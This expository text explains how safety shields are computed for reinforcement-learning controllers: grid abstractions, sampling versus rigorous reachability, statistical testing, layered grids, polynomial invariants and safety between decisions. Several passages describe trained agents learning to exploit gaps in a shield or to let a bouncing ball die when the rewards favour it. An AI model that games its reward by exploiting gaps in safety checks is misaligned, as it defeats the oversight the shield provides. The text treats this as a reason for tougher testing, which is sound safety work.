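These formulas contain only polynomials, so an algorithm can decide them, but Brorholt and colleagues note that it may take doubly exponential time. With trigonometric functions, such as those in the vehicle's equations, the general problem becomes undecidable. An earlier attempt failed even for the ball. In *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, the thesis in which the method began, Brorholt (2022) tried to eliminate the variables $p$, $v$, $\beta$ and $t'$ algebraically. This worked for free flight, but for the bounce, the mathematics program Maple produced intermediate equations hundreds of lines long and no usable answer.

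The growth bound from the vehicle example doesn't help either, because it assumes that neighbouring trajectories drift apart gradually. In the cell with heights from 0 to 1 and velocities from −9 to −8, some balls reach the floor within 0.1 seconds and some don't. Even if every bounce has the factor 0.85, the first group ends with velocities between 5.8 and 8.5 and the second between −10 and −9. With velocity intervals 1 wide, the ball can reach six cells, but a single box around all the outcomes would touch 19, including those for a ball lying still on the floor. Not hitting would then look unsafe whenever a bounce might be near, and hitting doesn't help when the ball is below 4 metres.

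### Enclosing the ball's path

A rigorous calculation has to track the balls that bounce separately from those that don't. JuliaReach, a software toolbox for reachability analysis, can do this for systems that combine smooth motion with jumps. It treats the cell as a set of starting states and computes a set guaranteed to contain every state reachable from them, possibly along with others. For the comparison, Brorholt and colleagues allowed every bounce factor in the range instead of drawing one at random. The resulting transitions overapproximate the real ones, so the soundness proof for grids applies.

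The method divides the control period into short time steps, because long steps give loose reachable sets that add spurious transitions. For the ball, the step had to be 0.001 seconds, so each calculation had 100 steps, and the program needed one calculation for every combination of cell and action.

### Simulating from sample points

The alternative is sampling, which the researchers call the "barbaric method", a name they credit to the computer scientist Oded Maler. For each cell and action, the algorithm places $n$ evenly spaced points in each dimension, or $n^k$ points in a $k$-dimensional system. It applies the action at each point, simulates one control period, and adds an arrow to the cell where the simulation ends. The safety game then runs as before.

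Every arrow found this way is a move the simulated ball can make. But the algorithm can miss arrows, so it underapproximates the transition relation, and the soundness theorem no longer applies. In the cell above, sampling only the corners finds four of the six reachable cells. Sampling three points per dimension finds a fifth, which a ball reaches when it starts at 0.5 metres with velocity −9, bounces, and ends with velocity 7.6. The sixth, with velocities from 8 to 9, appears only with five points per dimension, because a ball has to hit the floor late in the period to reach it.

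Missing those two cells does no harm here, because they contain the fastest-rising balls and the samples already include slower ones, which are in more danger. A missing arrow matters only if it leads to a cell that the game removes and every arrow found for the same action leads to a cell that the game keeps.

One simulation shows only one outcome of a bounce, so the 2023 paper gives two ways to handle randomness. The designer can treat the random factor as another dimension and place evenly spaced points along it too, which multiplies the number of simulations by $n$. Or, if one outcome is known to be the worst, the designer can simulate only that one. For the ball, Brorholt used the lowest factors for both bounces and hits, so the ball always keeps as little energy as possible.

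That choice takes little computation, but it assumes that less energy is never safer, which is plausible here, though the thesis doesn't prove it. The shield in the thesis has a staircase-shaped edge, which Brorholt tentatively attributes to the timing of the decisions: at some points in its arc the ball may offer no good opportunity to hit. A bounce that keeps more energy could in principle bring the ball to 4 metres at a less convenient moment. Adding sample points cannot reveal such a case if every simulation uses the lowest factor.

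### Forty-one hours or nineteen minutes

In the main comparison, Brorholt and colleagues computed shields with both methods on grids of 900,000 cells (width 0.02) and 3.6 million cells (width 0.01). They tested the sampled shields with an agent that picks actions at random, for a million runs of 120 seconds each.

| Cell width | Method | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Sampling, $n=2$ | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
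| 0.02 | Sampling, $n=4$ | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.02 | Sampling, $n=16$ | 11 min 3 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | Sampling, $n=2$ | 16 min 49 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | Sampling, $n=4$ | 19 min | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | Sampling, $n=16$ | 56 min 32 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Starting state counted as unsafe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

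JuliaReach needed 7.2 million reachability computations, one for each cell and action, averaging about 20 milliseconds each. Sampling with $n=4$ took about 0.16 milliseconds each, or 130 times less. With the longer time step, a full day of computing produced no usable shield, and on the coarser grid JuliaReach could not establish that a safe strategy exists. The two finished shields largely agree, though JuliaReach's is slightly more cautious.

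Forty-one hours may be acceptable for a shield that is computed only once, but the ball is an easy case for JuliaReach because it has only two continuous variables and its equations between bounces are linear. Nonlinear motion makes each calculation harder, and more variables multiply the number of cells. Sampling also becomes slower as variables are added. For an oil pump that must keep a tank's volume within limits, raising $n$ from 2 to 4 on a grid of 1.1 million cells increased the computing time from 32 minutes to more than five hours.

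### How many arrows are missing

To measure how often sampling misses a move, Brorholt and colleagues drew 100 million random states, with heights up to 15 metres and speeds up to 15 m/s. They simulated one random action from each and checked whether the abstraction had an arrow for the result. It had one in more than 99 per cent of cases with three sample points per dimension and cells no wider than 1. Adding sample points raised this percentage more than shrinking the cells did.

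A run of 120 seconds has 1,200 decisions, so an abstraction that misses one move in a hundred would on average fail to predict twelve of them. Most missed moves are harmless, for the reason given above. The shield also has some slack because the game accounts for the worst state in each cell. Brorholt and colleagues give this slack as one reason their shields hold up in tests, but nothing ensures that it covers every missed move.

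In the thesis, Brorholt measured the effect on the shield itself by computing one shield from 16 sample points per cell and another from 256, on a grid of 520,000 cells. The shields differed in 88 cells, where the 16-point shield allows an action that the 256-point shield forbids. This doesn't prove that the ball can stop bouncing from those cells, since the stricter result may come from merging states. But an error confined to 88 cells could easily escape a test that samples states uniformly.

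### What zero failures prove

The case for a sampled shield therefore depends on tests of the finished product. Suppose a run is unsafe with probability $q$, independently of the other runs. The chance that $N$ runs are all safe is $(1-q)^N$. A two-sided 99 per cent confidence interval leaves half a per cent at each end, so after $N$ safe runs its upper end is the value of $q$ for which

$$(1-q)^N=0.005,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q\approx\frac{5.3}{N}.$$

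If the true probability of an unsafe run were higher than this bound, $N$ safe runs would have had less than a 0.5 per cent chance of occurring. The bound is 0.00053 for 10,000 runs and 0.0000053 for a million. The 2023 comparison reports a safety probability of at least 99.9999 per cent for the ball's shields, but a million safe runs support only 99.9995 per cent, the figure it reports for the other systems.

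These results are strong for a game but weaker for a machine that has to run for years. For 10,000 runs, the upper end of the interval is one failure in 1,900 runs, or about one every two and a half days of continuous play. For a million runs, it is about one every 260 days. The bound is proportional to $1/N$, so showing that failures are ten times rarer takes ten times as many runs.

The bound also applies only to the agent in the test. Brorholt and colleagues chose a random agent because a trained one may have learned to act safely by itself and would then hardly test the shield. But for this ball, a random agent is also a rather weak test. A ball that rises to 7 metres gives the agent 11 or 12 chances to hit it. An agent that hits half the time passes up all of them in fewer than one arc in 2,000. The ball therefore usually has plenty of energy and stays away from the states in which the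 shield has to intervene.

An agent that never hits unless the shield forces it to is a harder test of the shield, because it repeatedly brings the ball to the edge of the safe region. Brorholt observed no deaths with such an agent. It needed 69 hits in 120 seconds, compared with about 37 for an agent trained behind the shield, because the shield intervenes only at the last moment, often when a hit adds little energy. The two agents take the ball through different states, so a million safe runs with one are weak evidence that the shield is safe with the other.

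Training may even reward an agent for finding gaps in the shield. The agent loses one point for each hit, and a dead ball needs no more hits. When Brorholt trained an unshielded agent with a penalty of only 10 points for each death, it learned to almost never hit the ball and lost it about five times per run. With these incentives and a defective shield, an agent would score higher if it found a way to let the ball die. It might find a gap that a random agent reaches once in a billion decisions, and training would then teach it to return there. Designers therefore need to repeat the test whenever they change the reward or retrain the agent.

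### A tool that builds the whole shield

In 2025, Brorholt and colleagues built the method into UPPAAL as UPPAAL COSHY. The user writes a model, states what must never happen, and gives the range and number of cells for each variable. The UPPAAL manual page *Syntax of Controller Synthesis* lists the command under "approximate-control queries". For the ball, the grid has 1,300 intervals of velocity and 550 of height. Each combination occurs twice, once for a ball in the air and once for a ball that has stopped, for a total of 1,430,000 cells. With three sample points per dimension, the tool computed the shield in 218 seconds.

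The tool also uses sampling to decide which cells are safe at the start. If a small unsafe patch lies between the sample points, the tool counts the whole cell as safe, which is a second way to lose soundness. This cannot happen with the ball. The model records separately whether the ball has stopped, so the states in a cell are either all safe or all unsafe.

The tool also handles randomness less systematically than the 2023 version. UPPAAL models can contain randomness in many forms, including inside program code, and the developers found it difficult to detect automatically. The tool therefore lets the simulator draw random values, so two computations with the same settings can now give different shields. It repeats each simulation $m$ times. With $m=1$, the setting for the ball, a simulated bounce has only a 10 per cent chance of being in the worst tenth of its range. With $m=20$, which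 the developers used for two systems with more randomness, the chance that at least one repetition is in that tenth is 88 per cent.

Random draws let the tool accept unbounded noise, such as noise from a normal distribution. Under the strict transition rule, such noise could carry the system from any cell to any other, so no shield would exist if even one cell were unsafe. Because sampling rarely produces the most extreme values, the tool can still return a shield. However, no shield can rule out failure under such noise, so the designer can have only statistical evidence of safety.

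To test the result, the developers trained an agent behind the ball's shield and penalized it only for hits, not for losing the ball, so it had an incentive to exploit any gap in the shield. In 10,000 runs it never lost the ball, which gives a confidence interval of 0 to 0.00053 for the probability of a loss, and it needed about 35 hits per run. An agent trained with the same penalty but no shield never hit the ball and lost it in every run. This test is smaller than the one with a million random runs, but arguably more searching.

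### States outside the grid

The ball's grid ends at 11 metres and 13 m/s, but repeated hits can send the ball beyond both limits. Brorholt and colleagues add one cell to the model to represent everything outside the grid. Every action in this cell leads back to it. The user can tell the tool to report an error when a simulation reaches this cell, to count the cell as safe or unsafe, or to decide by sampling states outside the grid.

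Counting the outside as unsafe is cautious, but it makes the shield forbid hits on a ball that is already fast, even though a fast ball is in no danger of dying. Counting it as safe avoids this. The outside then works much like the "paradise" state in the water tank's shield and has a similar weakness. The real ball returns from outside, but the model leaves this out, so the game doesn't check where the ball re-enters.

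The designer has to check that states outside the grid can be counted as safe. A rough calculation suggests that they can for the ball. After hitting the floor at 13 m/s, it keeps at least 11 m/s and rises to 6.2 metres, well within reach of the next hit. Brorholt had allowed both actions outside the grid for a similar reason, and enlarged the grid until the shield no longer restricted anything near the grid's upper and side edges. For a car that leaves the road, counting the outside as safe would be wrong.

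The automatic option does not always give a good classification. For the ball, it sampled a state in which the ball had stopped at a height of 22 metres with a velocity of 26 m/s. This state cannot occur, but it counts as unsafe because the ball has stopped. The tool therefore classified everything outside as unsafe and produced the more restrictive shield.

### Storing the result

A table with more than a million entries is inconvenient for a small embedded computer. Since most neighbouring cells allow the same actions, the tool comes with a program that merges them into larger rectangles. Starting from one cell, the program extends a rectangle in one direction at a time. It accepts an extension only if all the cells in the rectangle allow the same actions, the rectangle doesn't overlap a finished one, and the remainder of any existing region it cuts is a single rectangle. The program stores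 the result as a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions such as whether the velocity is below a certain value.

For the ball, merging the cells took 53 seconds and reduced 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions. The smaller shield allows the same actions in every state, so it is just as safe and permissive. Merging doesn't make the shield faster to compute, though, because the merging program takes the full grid as input.

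### From 520,000 cells to 650

Reducing the grid itself requires coordinates that suit the ball, and the mechanical energy per kilogram is a good candidate:

$$e=9.81\,p+\tfrac12v^2.$$

Energy stays constant in free flight, but each cell of a grid in height and velocity contains states with slightly different energies. A path in the model can therefore lose a little energy every time it switches to another state in the same cell. With cells 0.02 wide, two states in one cell can differ in energy by roughly $0.02\,(9.81+|v|)$. A ball that leaves the floor at 10 m/s has an energy of 50 and flies for about 20 control periods, so the model could lose up to about 6 units during the flight. A bounce removes between 3 and 14 units. With cells ten times as wide, the possible loss in flight would exceed the ball's entire energy, which is why the original coordinates need such a fine grid.

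In their work on changing coordinates, Brorholt and colleagues replaced height with energy and kept velocity:

$$f(p,v)=(9.81\,p+\tfrac12v^2,\ v).$$

In free flight, the ball now stays in the same energy interval while its velocity falls by 0.98 each period, so the model loses no energy before the next bounce. The grid shrank from 520,000 cells to 650, and computing the shield took 1.3 seconds.

Energy and velocity together determine the ball's height, so they lose no information. Keeping height instead of velocity would not have worked, because energy and height determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling. At 5 metres and 5 m/s, a hit sends a rising ball downwards at 8.5 m/s or more but has no effect on a falling one. A cell that contains both states would have to allow for the hit failing even when the ball is rising.

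The same change works in UPPAAL COSHY. The grid has 25 intervals of energy and 26 of velocity, again doubled to record whether the ball has stopped, which gives 1,300 cells. The tool computed the shield in 5 seconds and merged the cells into 79 regions.

Both of these shields still rely on samples, so they lack the guarantee that JuliaReach gave. But a grid of 650 cells with two actions needs 1,300 reachability calculations instead of 7.2 million. At the earlier average of 20 milliseconds, these would take less than half a minute. Each one would probably take longer, because a box in energy and velocity is a larger, curved region in height and velocity. Even if each took a hundred times as long, the rigorous shield would be ready in under an hour. Enclosing the curved region would also add spurious transitions.

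## A voltage converter: choosing and refining the cell size

The bouncing ball needs only 650 cells when its state is described by energy and velocity, but many systems have no coordinate as convenient as energy. The designer then has to find a cell size small enough for a shield to exist and large enough for a computer to handle the grid. In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues tried several sizes on a DC-DC boost converter, a circuit that here raises a direct-current voltage from 10 to 15 volts. The agent chooses between storing energy in a coil and releasing it to the output. The output has to stay within 0.5 volts of 15, and the agent's penalty grows with the voltage error and the number of times it switches.

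### Counting cells

If variable $i$ ranges from $a_i$ to $b_i$ and its cells are $\gamma_i$ wide, a grid in $k$ variables has

$$N=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\left\lceil\frac{b_i-a_i}{\gamma_i}\right\rceil$$

cells, so halving every width multiplies $N$ by about $2^k$. In a cruise-control problem from the same experiments, halving the width took the grid from 190,000 cells to 1.5 million, the eightfold growth one expects with three variables. The converter's grid grew only about fourfold, from 1.7 to 7.0 million cells. This suggests that the cell width applies to just two variables, the current in the coil and the output voltage, although the shield also depends on the resistance of the load.

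The table shows how far 7 million cells go if the designer divides them evenly among more variables.

| Variables | Growth when every width halves | Intervals per variable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 2,645 |
| 3 | 8 times | 191 |
| 4 | 16 times | 51 |
| 6 | 64 times | 13 |
| 8 | 256 times | 7 |
| 16 | 65,536 times | 2 |

If the designer halves the cell widths and also doubles the number of sample points per dimension, the number of simulations grows by a factor of $4^k$.

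### A shield that needed missing transitions

Brorholt and colleagues computed shields for the converter with three cell widths, which divide the permitted 1-volt band into 20, 50 and 100 intervals. They used two, three or four sample points per dimension.

| Cell width | Cells | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 310,000 | Shield, 41 s | Start unsafe, 1 min 50 s | Start unsafe, 3 min 30 s |
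| 0.02 | 1.7 million | Shield, 3 min 43 s | Shield, 8 min 59 s | Shield, 18 min 11 s |
| 0.01 | 7.0 million | Shield, 15 min 48 s | Shield, 38 min 26 s | Shield, 1 h 19 min |

"Start unsafe" means the game removed the cell containing the initial state. All seven shields passed the same kind of statistical test as the ball's shield.

In the top row, sampling with two points produced a shield, but sampling with three did not. The paper reports only the outcomes, so the following explanation is an inference from how sampling works. The two-point shield existed only because its samples had missed transitions. The transitions found with three points were enough for the game to remove the starting cell. The complete transition relation contains all of these, and extra transitions can never bring a cell back, so a grid of this width has no sound shield for that starting state.

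The two-point shield may still be safe. The missing arrows may matter only in sequences the real converter can't follow, and the results on the finer grids suggest that a controller can keep the converter safe from the same start. But the shield may also have a gap that the test agent rarely reached. The statistical test can't distinguish these cases. Repeating the computation with one more sample point per dimension took less than two minutes and exposed a problem that the simulated runs had not.

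By the same reasoning, once the game on a sampled abstraction removes a cell, more samples cannot restore it on that grid, provided the simulator is accurate, but they may still remove a cell that the game kept. In the cruise-control problem with cells of width 1, and for an oil pump with cells of width 0.2, two points per dimension were enough to remove the starting cell, so only a finer grid could help. Halving the width produced a shield in both cases. For the converter, with cells of width 0.02 and 0.01, the result did not change as the points per dimension increased from two to four. This is reassuring but does not prove that a fifth point would leave it unchanged.

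### Trying coarse cells first

A uniform grid fine enough for the most delicate part of the state space is needlessly fine elsewhere. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) uses several grids, called layers, over the same states. Layer 1 is the finest, and each further layer doubles both the cell width and the control period. If the period stayed short, the system would often end it in the same large cell where it started, and the model would record an arrow from the cell to itself instead of progress.

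The algorithm keeps a set $\Psi$ of layer-1 cells that it has not yet ruled out. At the start, $\Psi$ contains every layer-1 cell that lies inside the safe set. Each round then goes as follows:

1. In the coarsest layer, take the cells that lie entirely inside $\Psi$ and compute their transitions. Keep a cell if some action, held for that layer's period, leads only to cells inside $\Psi$.
2. In the next finer layer, do the same for the parts of $\Psi$ that no coarser cell has covered. Continue down to layer 1.
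3. Discard whatever no layer could keep. If this changes $\Psi$, start another round from the coarsest layer. Otherwise stop.

The algorithm is "lazy", meaning that it computes a cell's transitions only when a search reaches that cell. If a large cell passes the test in every round, the algorithm never explores the small cells inside it.

An earlier method by the same group finished eliminating cells in one layer before moving to the next, so it kept a coarse cell only if the system could stay safe using coarse cells alone. The lazy method runs one elimination step per layer, so it can also keep a coarse cell when staying safe requires finer cells nearby. Hsu and colleagues compare the two on an example much like the satellite, in which a point circles the origin among obstacles and the agent can control the radius. The earlier method used the largest cells only in a small region. The lazy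 method used them almost everywhere, with finer cells around the obstacles and along the boundary, and took half the time.

### Why mixing the layers is sound

Each layer has a feedback refinement relation to the system sampled at that layer's period. The layers generally have no such relation to each other, because holding an action for one period leads to a different state than holding it for two. The soundness proof therefore includes no comparison between layers.

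When the algorithm stops, every state in $\Psi$ lies in a kept cell of at least one layer. Each kept cell has an action that is certain to bring the system back into $\Psi$ if held for the layer's period. The controller finds the coarsest kept cell that contains the current state and applies that cell's action for the layer's period. Because the system is then back in $\Psi$, the controller can always repeat this step. The guarantee holds only at the moments when the controller chooses an action, and these moments are further apart when the cells are large.

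Hsu and colleagues also prove that using several layers loses no safe states compared with using the finest grid alone. A layer-1 cell is removed from $\Psi$ only if it also fails the layer-1 test, so every cell that the finest grid alone would keep stays in $\Psi$ through every round.

This second result concerns states, but a shield also has to preserve actions. A large cell may pass because one action is safe throughout it, while other actions are safe only in parts of it or only for a short time. A shield read directly from the large cell would forbid those other actions. The shield could instead check the agent's proposed action on the finest grid and allow it if every successor lies in $\Psi$, which is sound for the same reason as before. But this check needs the transitions that the lazy algorithm skipped, so the shield would have to compute them beforehand and lose the saved computation,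 or compute them while the agent is running.

### The converter in layers

Hsu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a boost converter whose units and parameters differ from those above. The current must stay between 1.15 and 1.55 and the rescaled voltage between 5.45 and 5.85. The finest cells are 0.0005 wide, which gives 800 intervals per variable and 640,000 cells, and the shortest control period is 0.0625. In layer 6, the coarsest, the cells are 0.016 wide, the period is 2, and 625 cells cover the safe set. The six layers together have about 853,000 cells, a third more than the finest grid alone, so the extra layers save time only if the program leaves most of the fine cells unexplored.

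With six layers, cells from the two coarsest layers cover most of the safe set. As the number of layers grew, the lazy algorithm became significantly faster than both the earlier method and SCOTS, a standard tool that uses one grid. With one layer, it was slightly slower than SCOTS because of the extra bookkeeping. The earlier method found no safe cells when it had more than four layers, while the lazy algorithm could use seven.

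The converter's equations show why the controller cannot use the largest cells alone. Storing energy for 2 time units raises the current from 1.15, the lowest permitted value, to about 1.77, well above the upper limit. In layer 6 the controller can therefore only release energy. Releasing energy lowers the current by roughly 0.05 or more per time unit everywhere in the safe set, so if the controller were restricted to layer 6, the current would fall below the lower limit within about eight time units. With the other layers available, the controller can release energy in long steps and switch to a finer layer whenever it has to store some. But a shield taken directly from the layer-6 cells would forbid storing energy even where doing so briefly is safe.

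The benefit also depends on how much of the state space needs fine cells. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to reaching a target while avoiding obstacles, and tests it on the vehicle from the maze example, with disturbances added. The computation took 3,408 seconds with a single fine grid, 2,701 with three layers computed in full, and 609 with the lazy version. With 20 obstacles, however, the lazy version had to explore the entire finest layer and was slightly slower than computing everything in advance.

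### Moving the grid lines

The 2023 sampling method used one cell width for all dimensions. UPPAAL COSHY, by Brorholt and colleagues, allows a separate width for each. A designer who needs a finer division of only one of three variables can halve that variable's width, which doubles the number of cells, whereas halving a shared width would multiply it by eight.

Peper, Gast and colleagues (2026), in *$S^3$*, let the widths vary within a dimension too. The designer fixes the number $m$ of intervals, and an optimisation program decides where the lines between them go. It adjusts one unrestricted number $\omega_j$ per interval and converts these numbers into widths:

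$$\eta_j=(b-a)\,\frac{\ln(1+e^{\omega_j})}{\sum_{l=1}^{m}\ln(1+e^{\omega_l})}.$$

The widths are always positive and add up to the full range, so every choice of numbers gives a valid grid. For each grid, the program encloses the reachable states using a linear approximation plus a bound on its error. The abstraction therefore stays sound even if the optimisation goes badly, though it is then more conservative.

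The program is designed to reduce how far a path in the abstraction can stray from the real trajectory. This distance is slow to compute and has no usable gradient, so Peper and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation. In their three case studies, the approximation tracked the true measure closely and helped to reduce it. But the controller must be known in advance, because the method optimises the grid for one fixed way of moving through the state space, whereas a shield has to handle any action the agent proposes. Straying also matters less to a shield when it happens far from anything unsafe, which the measure doesn't take into account.

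A designer who refines a grid also has to know when to stop. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) gives a test for monotone systems, in which a state that starts higher stays higher. It builds two abstractions on the same grid. A safety controller computed on the first works on the real system but may cover too few states. The second covers at least every state from which the real system can stay safe, and is used only for measurement. If the two sets of states nearly coincide, further refinement can add little. In the paper's example, a grid of 280 by 60 cells was enough for the controller to cover almost all the states that any controller could keep safe.

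### Polynomials instead of cells

All these methods still start from a grid. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) argue that finite abstractions of complex environments are typically either too coarse to be useful or have too many states to analyse, and that automatic tools often take hours even for simple systems with four variables. They instead describe the safe region with a formula.

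They start with a trained neural network and look for a much simpler program $P$ that behaves similarly, usually one that multiplies each state variable by a constant and adds the results. A solver then searches for a polynomial $E$ that satisfies three conditions:

$$E(s)>0 \text{ if } s \text{ is unsafe},\qquad E(s)\le0 \text{ if } s \text{ is initial},\qquad E(s')\le E(s) \text{ for every step } s\to s' \text{ under } P.$$

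If $E$ starts at or below zero and never increases, it never becomes positive, so $P$ never reaches an unsafe state. The region where $E(s)\le0$ is called an inductive invariant. The shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is in the region, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes the action of $P$, which is certain to keep the system in the region. If the region doesn't contain some initial states, the search finds another program and polynomial for those. A pendulum that must stay within 23 degrees of upright needed three programs and three polynomials.

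A polynomial of degree $d$ in $k$ variables has $\binom{k+d}{d}$ coefficients. For degree 4, this is 15 with two variables and 4,845 with sixteen. A grid over sixteen variables would have 43 million cells even with only three intervals per variable. Zhu and colleagues computed shields for 15 systems with 2 to 18 variables, taking from 41 seconds to about 20 minutes per system. In a thousand simulated runs per system, the unshielded networks violated safety on eight of the 15, and the shields prevented all the violations.

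Choosing the polynomial's degree, however, involves the same tradeoff between too coarse and too large. For the pendulum, the search found no suitable polynomial of degree 2 within two hours. Degree 4 worked, and degree 8 reduced interventions from 40,542 to 30,787. For a platoon of eight cars, with 16 variables, degree 2 took 173 seconds and degree 4 took 540, while degree 8, which has about 735,000 coefficients, exceeded the two-hour limit.

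The region also depends on which simple programs the search finds. It excludes states from which only a more complicated strategy is safe, whereas a safety game covers every strategy available on its grid. The pendulum's proof applies to equations in which Zhu and colleagues approximated the non-polynomial terms, so the guarantee extends to the original model only if the approximation error is also bounded.

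Later results don't support the objection for systems with two or three variables. The converter's shields took between 4 and 79 minutes on the two finer grids, and the cruise-control shields took between 13 and 36 minutes. These times are for sampled transitions, but Reissig and colleagues had already computed rigorous transitions for the DC-9's 9.3 million cells in 11 minutes. Storage is also less of an obstacle than one might expect from the cell counts. Corsi and colleagues point out that grid methods can usually work with binary decision diagrams, which represent sets of cells compactly instead of listing each cell.

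The objection is harder to dismiss for systems with four or more variables. Brorholt and colleagues could not compute a grid shield that kept both the pole upright and the cart within its range, even with their change of coordinates. Zhu and colleagues' shield for a cart-pole with both requirements took 998 seconds, although the two versions differ in their limits and available actions. A grid handled six variables for the robot arm, but only after a lower-level controller had reduced the arm to a point with simple motion. The eight-car platoon has 16 variables, far more than any grid described here.

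## A braking car: safety between control decisions

The soundness proofs so far cover the system only at the moments when the agent chooses an action. A car that drives at 1.2 m/s and decides every 0.5 seconds moves 0.6 metres between decisions. Suppose a barrier stands across the road from 10.0 to 10.4 metres. A car that makes one decision at 9.9 metres will make its next at 10.5 metres. Both positions are safe, but the car has driven through the barrier between them.

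A shield can miss a collision between control decisions even when the model's transitions are exact. Suppose the position cells are 0.2 metres wide, and the agent can either drive at 1.2 m/s or stand still. Each driving step covers exactly three cells, so the model has no spurious transitions. Driving from the cells 9.4–9.6 and 9.6–9.8 ends inside the barrier, so the shield forbids it. Driving from the cell 9.8–10.0 ends on the far side, in the cell 10.4–10.6, so the shield allows it. An agent rewarded for progress could learn to stop in that starting cell and then drive through the barrier.

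A thicker obstacle doesn't solve the problem either, because one action can take the system into the unsafe set and out again. If a car moves towards a wall at 1 m/s while accelerating away from it at 4 m/s², it gets 12.5 centimetres closer to the wall before returning to where it started, all within half a second.

Mallik, Schmuck and colleagues wrote in *Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* (2016) that most work on such abstractions compares the system and model only at decision times or treats time as discrete. Hsu and colleagues call it "common practice" to ensure safety only at those times, and say this tacitly assumes there are no "holes" between consecutive cells a trajectory visits. The car above leaves such a hole because it skips both barrier cells.

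### Checking the whole period

The most direct remedy is to check every state on the way. Let $R_{[0,\tau]}(s,a)$ be the set of states that the system can pass through at any time during a control period of length $\tau$ that starts in $s$ with action $a$. The abstraction offers $a$ in cell $C$ only if

$$R_{[0,\tau]}(s,a)\subseteq\varphi\quad\text{for every } s\in C,$$

and the safety game then runs as before. In the barrier example, driving from the cell 9.8–10.0 sweeps through everything up to 10.6 metres, so the abstraction no longer offers it.

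During the period, the system only has to stay inside $\varphi$. It may pass through states from which no action would be safe, because the agent doesn't have to choose an action there. At the end of the period, it must be in a safe cell. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer et al., 2025) bases its method on the same two conditions and also requires that the actuators can carry out every allowed command.

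The condition requires an enclosure of the whole path. A program can compute one by dividing the period into short intervals and enclosing all the states in each one, as JuliaReach did for the ball. Checking only a few moments within the period shortens the unchecked gaps but doesn't eliminate them.

### A machine-checked proof for one period

Numerical programs make rounding errors, and Hellwig and colleagues note that nobody has formally verified a reachability tool based on zonotopes. For more certainty, they check the result with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. It checks what they call a control envelope, a set $E$ of pairs of states and permitted commands, which is a shield without a grid.

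Their central theorem reduces safety for all time to two claims about a single period. If the system starts a period with a pair in $E$, then

1. it stays in the safe set throughout the period, and
2. at the end of the period, some command forms a pair in $E$ with the new state.

In the prover's logic, a continuous motion may stop at any moment up to the end of the period, so a property that holds at every possible stopping point holds at every moment of the period.

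A car that brakes at 1 m/s² shows how the argument works. Let $x$ be its position, $v\ge0$ its speed and $W$ the position of a wall. The envelope allows two commands under these conditions:

$$\text{brake if } x+\tfrac12v^2\le W,\qquad \text{coast if } x+v\tau+\tfrac12v^2\le W.$$

While the car brakes, $x+\tfrac12v^2$ changes at the rate $v+v\cdot(-1)=0$, so it never exceeds $W$. The car therefore stays in front of the wall and may brake again at the next decision. While the car coasts, it advances by at most $v\tau$, which keeps it in front of the wall and leaves $\tfrac12v^2$ of road at the end of the period, so it may brake then. Because both commands keep the car in front of the wall and allow it to brake at the next decision, it never reaches the wall.

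For more complicated systems, Hellwig and colleagues describe the motion with polynomials whose error bounds KeYmaera X can derive. To show that one zonotope lies inside another, a numerical program searches for a certificate and KeYmaera X checks it, which takes far less work than deciding containment from scratch. An error in the search cannot produce a false proof. The proof still depends on the equations being right and the decisions arriving on time.

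### Widening the unsafe set

A designer who already has an abstraction for the decision times can keep its transitions and enlarge the obstacle. If the car's speed never exceeds $M$, it is enough to widen the unsafe set by

$$\frac{M\tau}{2}$$

on every side. To see why, suppose the car is inside the original obstacle at some time $t$. The nearer of the two decisions before and after $t$ is at most $\tau/2$ away, and the car covers at most $M\tau/2$ in that time. At that decision, the car is therefore inside the widened obstacle. So if the car is outside the widened obstacle at every decision, it never touches the original one.

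With $M=1.2$ and $\tau=0.5$, the margin is 0.3 metres. The barrier extends from 9.7 to 10.7 metres, so the car cannot cross it in one step of 0.6 metres. A margin of 0.1 metres would be enough to stop the car from driving straight through. The other 0.2 metres guard against the car driving 0.3 metres forwards and 0.3 metres back within one period, which a bound on speed alone doesn't exclude.

The bound has to hold throughout the period, including for speed gained after the decision. If the grid records the car's speed $v$ and its acceleration never exceeds $A$, the margin can vary with the speed. In half a period the car covers at most

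$$\frac{v\tau}{2}+\frac{A\tau^2}{8},$$

so a car moving at 0.2 m/s with $A=1$ needs a margin of about 0.08 metres.

For a wall with nothing safe behind it, the second term alone is enough. Between two decisions, the car's path deviates from the straight line between its two positions by at most $A\tau^2/8$, because the deviation is zero at both ends and its second derivative never exceeds $A$. If the straight line between any two safe positions is also safe, shrinking the safe set by this amount (3 centimetres in the example) therefore keeps the car safe between decisions. This doesn't work for the barrier, because the straight line from one side to the other passes through it.

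Das, Sawarkar and Jagtap (2026), in *Scalable and Approximation-Free Symbolic Control for Unknown Euler–Lagrange Systems*, use a margin of the first kind for robot arms and similar machines. They know only bounds on the forces and masses involved, not the exact equations. Their method therefore builds the abstraction for an imaginary ball that moves through the space of possible joint positions. The grid controller chooses the velocity of the ball's centre, and a second controller keeps the real machine inside the ball. The total margin is

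$$\lambda+\frac{\bar u h}{2}+\eta,$$

where $\lambda$ is the ball's radius, $\bar u$ the greatest speed of its centre, $h$ the control period and $\eta$ the cell width. The cell width appears because a cell counts as an obstacle only if all of it lies inside the enlarged obstacle, so the centre may be in a cell that straddles the edge.

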